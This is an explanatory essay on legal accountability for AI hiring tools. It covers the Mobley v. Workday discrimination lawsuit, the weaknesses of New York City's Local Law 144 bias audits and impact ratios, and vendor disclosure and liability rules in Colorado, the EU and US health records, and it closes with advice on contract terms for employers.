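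The plaintiffs later added claims under California law. Workday argued that this law didn't apply to people who lived and sought work outside the state, but Lin rejected this argument on 22 June 2026 because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under this law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. Workday therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its customers would not be liable.

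Lin also let another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, continue with a disability claim. Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software penalizes applicants for signs such as gaps for medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports Workday's public response that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This doesn't fully answer Hughes's claim, because a model that never sees a diagnosis can still mark an applicant down for time spent in treatment. Hughes still has to prove that Workday's model does this.

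In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday argues that they cannot, relying on rulings by two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country. If the appeals court for California eventually agrees with those rulings, the federal age claim could fail regardless of what the evidence shows about the software.

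#### Workday's reply

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. So far, courts have ruled only on which claims may continue, who may join them and what evidence the two sides must hand over. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools make no hiring decisions. It told HR Dive, a trade publication, that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes."

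The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege race, sex, age or disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which is based on the two filings, Workday argues that the three features at issue came from two companies that trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also says that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that the AI ever scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

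Workday has a serious point about missing evidence. In the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 of the employers had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 had not, so the AI can't have scored the applicants at about four-fifths of them. Workday adds that people report being rejected or hearing nothing from both groups of employers. This comparison is much weaker, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected and people who join a lawsuit have usually done badly everywhere. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at the same employer before and after it switched the feature on.

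#### Who holds the evidence

That test requires applicants' ages, their scores and the employers' decisions, which the plaintiffs have had trouble getting. They asked Workday for its customers' data on applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge refused the request on 29 May 2026 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs that the data should come from Workday. In November Workday argued that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data they did obtain didn't include it.

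The magistrate judge also let Workday withhold the results of its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for those tests to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. She held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet. A vendor can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias while keeping the results from the people who accuse it of bias. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to arrange their testing this way. This may be sound advice, but it discourages vendors from showing the results to customers, since sharing privileged material with outsiders can waive the privilege.

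Finding out which employers used Workday's software was difficult. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) accepted that revealing its customer list could harm Workday, and proposed that people who wanted to join the case enter the employers' names themselves. An applicant who had sent hundreds of applications over five years would have to remember which employers they had applied to.

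### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law to require employers to publish test results for hiring software even if no one has sued. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must get an independent bias audit every year, which tests whether the tool selects or scores groups of people at different rates. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city can fine violators $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

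The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 160 of the men (40%) and 90 of the women (30%), the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The tool's ratio here is 0.75, but it would have reached 0.8 if six more women had advanced (96 of 300, or 32%). Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish any ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws still ban discrimination and a low published ratio might prompt a lawsuit.

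#### What the ratio misses

The ratio does not depend on the number of applicants. If a tool advances four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is again 0.75, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 1.

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the calculation leaves them out. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 500 men and 170 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.85. It also advances 40 of another 200 people who gave no answer. If all 200 were women, the true rate for women would be 210 out of 700, or 30%, and the ratio 0.75. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find and concluded that missing data of this kind could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule.

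If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers seldom interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men, no woman gets an interview.

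Gerchick and colleagues also criticise audits that combine data without explaining how. Combining two employers' results can reverse the picture:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 100 of 400 (25%) | 105 of 400 (26%) | 1.05 |

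The tool disadvantages women at both employers, but women do slightly better than men in the combined figures because most women applied to the employer that advances more people. A vendor that publishes one audit for all its customers could unintentionally produce a misleading figure like this.

The New York audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity. They don't have to measure the traits at issue in Mobley's age claim and Hughes's disability claim. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job, or what recruiters do with its scores.

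### How far employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices about the tools from 13 (3%).

These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided the law doesn't cover it, or might have put the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer complies but can't establish that it doesn't.

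The published results were mostly favourable. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the impact ratios in this first set of reports were above 0.8. The tools may be good, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' explanation that lawyers may consider ignoring the law less risky than publishing evidence that a plaintiff could use. One continuing violation could cost an employer at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a large discrimination case can cost much more.

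The city's enforcement did little to change this calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 in the law's first two years. The audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies. It adds that the department relied on complaints and had received two. When the auditors made 12 test calls to complain about a hiring tool, the city routed three of them correctly.

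Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, even when the phone line for making them works. Applicants normally learn from the notice that an employer uses a tool, so those who don't receive one are unlikely to know they have something to complain about.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve, and DLA Piper advised employers in January to prepare for stricter enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The study may produce better evidence, but it does not change the definition of a covered tool.

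Published audits may also matter less to applicants than the law's drafters hoped. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. An independent bias audit made people 6.8 percentage points more likely to choose a system. The right to have a person review a rejection added 15.6 points, and having a person make the decision added about 27. Job seekers rarely get to make such choices in practice. The order makes sense, though, because an audit doesn't help a rejected applicant challenge the decision in her own case.

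### When a tool only assists

Much of the uncertainty about compliance comes from how the city defines a covered tool. A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the department's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

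Suppose two employers buy the same ranking software. The first gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and a written test 25%. Because the score counts most, this employer needs an audit. The second uses weights of 33%, 34% and 33%. Because its interview counts slightly more than the score, this employer can decide that the law doesn't apply. An applicant would notice no difference between the two, and the law gives her no way to challenge the second employer's decision.

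These weights also describe what the employer intends, which may differ from what happens. If recruiters interview only the ten highest-ranked candidates, everyone else is rejected before an interview can affect the decision. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants were free to ignore a biased shortlist but mostly followed it. An employer can therefore honestly write that its recruiters decide, even though the software determines most outcomes.

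Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* confirms that employers are exempt from the law if managers play the predominant role in the decision. It describes state bills that would end this exemption and let applicants sue vendors as well as employers. Colorado's statute already has a wider test, under which a score need only be more than a trivial factor in the outcome. More companies will have to comply with a test like that, including some whose recruiters make their own judgments, but a company can't escape it by adjusting a score's weight by one percentage point.

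### What vendors must hand over

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, who usually rent their tools from vendors and can't see the training data. Three other sets of rules require vendors to give their customers information.

| Rule | What the vendor must provide | Changes to the system | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Intended and known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limits, instructions for monitoring and human review | Notice of material updates within a reasonable time | Applies from 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |
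| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for use, including the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and how to collect its logs | Changes the vendor planned in advance | Applies from 2 December 2027 to hiring and credit tools |
| US certification rules for electronic health records | 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool the vendor supplies | Information kept up to date | Applied from January 2025; proposal to remove it, December 2025 |

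#### Colorado's division of liability

Colorado's statute also divides liability between a vendor and its customer when someone sues over discrimination. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, each is liable in proportion to its fault, but the vendor is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. If a vendor sells a tool for ranking call-centre staff and an employer uses it to choose managers, the employer is liable for any resulting discrimination.

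Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 70% at fault and the employer 30%. The vendor pays $70,000 and the employer $30,000. Unless another law makes them jointly liable, she can't collect the employer's share from the vendor, so if the employer is bankrupt she loses $30,000. The split is fair between the two companies, but it puts the risk of bankruptcy on the applicant. She or the court also needs evidence from both companies to work out who did what.

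The compliance records that Colorado requires both companies to keep should make that somewhat easier, because they must include version numbers, change logs and documentation of material updates.

#### Instructions for use in the EU

Under the AI Act, a vendor must explain in its instructions how to interpret the system's output and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. The deploying company must follow the instructions, monitor the system and tell the vendor about serious incidents. If the vendor warns in the instructions that a CV-ranking tool is unreliable for people with foreign degrees and an employer uses it for them anyway, the employer can't easily blame the vendor.

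A deploying company can also legally become the vendor if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants would take on the vendor's duties, including technical documentation, for a model it didn't build and knows little about.

#### Source attributes in health records

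On paper, American hospitals get the most detailed information of the three. The federal health department certifies electronic record software, and a rule it published in January 2024 requires vendors of certified products to let users see 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply with the software. These include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the data behind it, how the developer checked for fairness, and how well the tool performed on outside data. A hospital considering a sepsis model could look up whether anyone had tested it on data other than the vendor's own.

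The vendor can leave some of the most useful fields empty, including those on outside testing, as long as the software shows that the information is missing. An empty field still shows the hospital what to ask about. A bigger gap is that the vendor has to fill in the fields only for tools it supplies. If the hospital buys a prediction tool elsewhere and connects it to its records, the software only has to give the hospital a place to enter the information.

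In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement, as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on software developers. Large hospitals could ask for the same information in their contracts, but small ones would probably lose the most because they are less able to insist on it or to test a tool themselves.

### Terms worth having in a contract

The law leaves much of the division of responsibility to the vendor and its customer. After the June ruling against Workday, the lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* advised employers to review their vendors' warranties, indemnities and duties to comply with the law, as well as their own rights to audit the tools.

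An audit right lets the customer test the tool or see the vendor's test results. General test results are of limited use. CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026) passes on advice from Warden AI, which assesses such tools, to test them on the employer's own jobs and at every stage of the process, because a tool that works well on retail CVs may not work well on engineers' CVs. Warden AI has an interest in more testing, but its advice is consistent with what hospitals found when they used Epic's sepsis model. The contract should also provide for tests whose results the customer may see and keep, because the customer may never get the results of tests the vendor runs through its lawyers.

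The customer also needs logs that record, for each applicant, whether the AI feature was on, which version ran, what data it used and what it produced. If all of Workday's customers had kept such logs and had to produce them, the logs would resolve the dispute over whether the AI scored 15,000 people. The contract should let the customer export its logs in a usable form and still access them after changing vendors, since lawsuits often come years after the decision.

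A vendor's update can change whom a customer selects even if the customer's rules stay the same. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more, which is 30% of applicants. If an update raises scores so that 45% reach 70, the employer would notice because it would have 50% more interviews. If the update instead raised younger applicants' scores and lowered older applicants' scores, the total might stay at 30% and nobody would notice. A useful contract clause requires the vendor to give notice before an update and allow the customer time to run both versions on the same applications.

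An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses. An employer might want the vendor to pay if the tool proves discriminatory, while the vendor might want the employer to pay if the employer misused the tool. Vendors often cap what they will pay at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, an employer that pays $30,000 a year and loses a $2 million case would recover 1.5% of its loss. Wilson Sonsini explains that in Colorado, clauses that shift liability from one side to the other will be void, with some exceptions, so an employer there might not recover even that much. An indemnity also does nothing to prevent discrimination, and an employer may be less careful if it thinks the vendor carries the risk.

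### Why small buyers seldom get them

A large bank can refuse to sign until it gets these terms. A firm with 80 employees usually accepts the vendor's standard contract, because the vendor would rather lose the sale than negotiate. One reason is the staff time that audits would take. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and if each had an annual audit that took two days of Workday staff time, the audits would take more than 23,000 working days a year, the work of about 100 full-time employees.

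Small buyers would also struggle to use the rights even if they had them. A firm with 30 male and 30 female applicants a year can't learn much from an impact ratio, since a difference of three people can move it from 0.75 to 1. Such a firm probably has nobody who can read a validation report, and a lawyer's fee for negotiating the contract might exceed the price of the software.

Small buyers could share the work of checking a vendor's tool. A trade association could commission one independent audit of a popular tool and share it with its members. The audit would report results separately for each type of job, since combined results could hide a problem. Private companies could also adapt the model contract clauses that the EU has published for public bodies that buy AI. Legal duties such as Colorado's help small firms more than large ones, because vendors owe those duties to every customer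 without negotiation.

A small employer that can't get logs, test results or notice of changes also has the simpler option of switching the AI features off, which Workday says its customers can do, and having someone read the applications. Reading 60 applications a year at 12 minutes each takes 12 hours.
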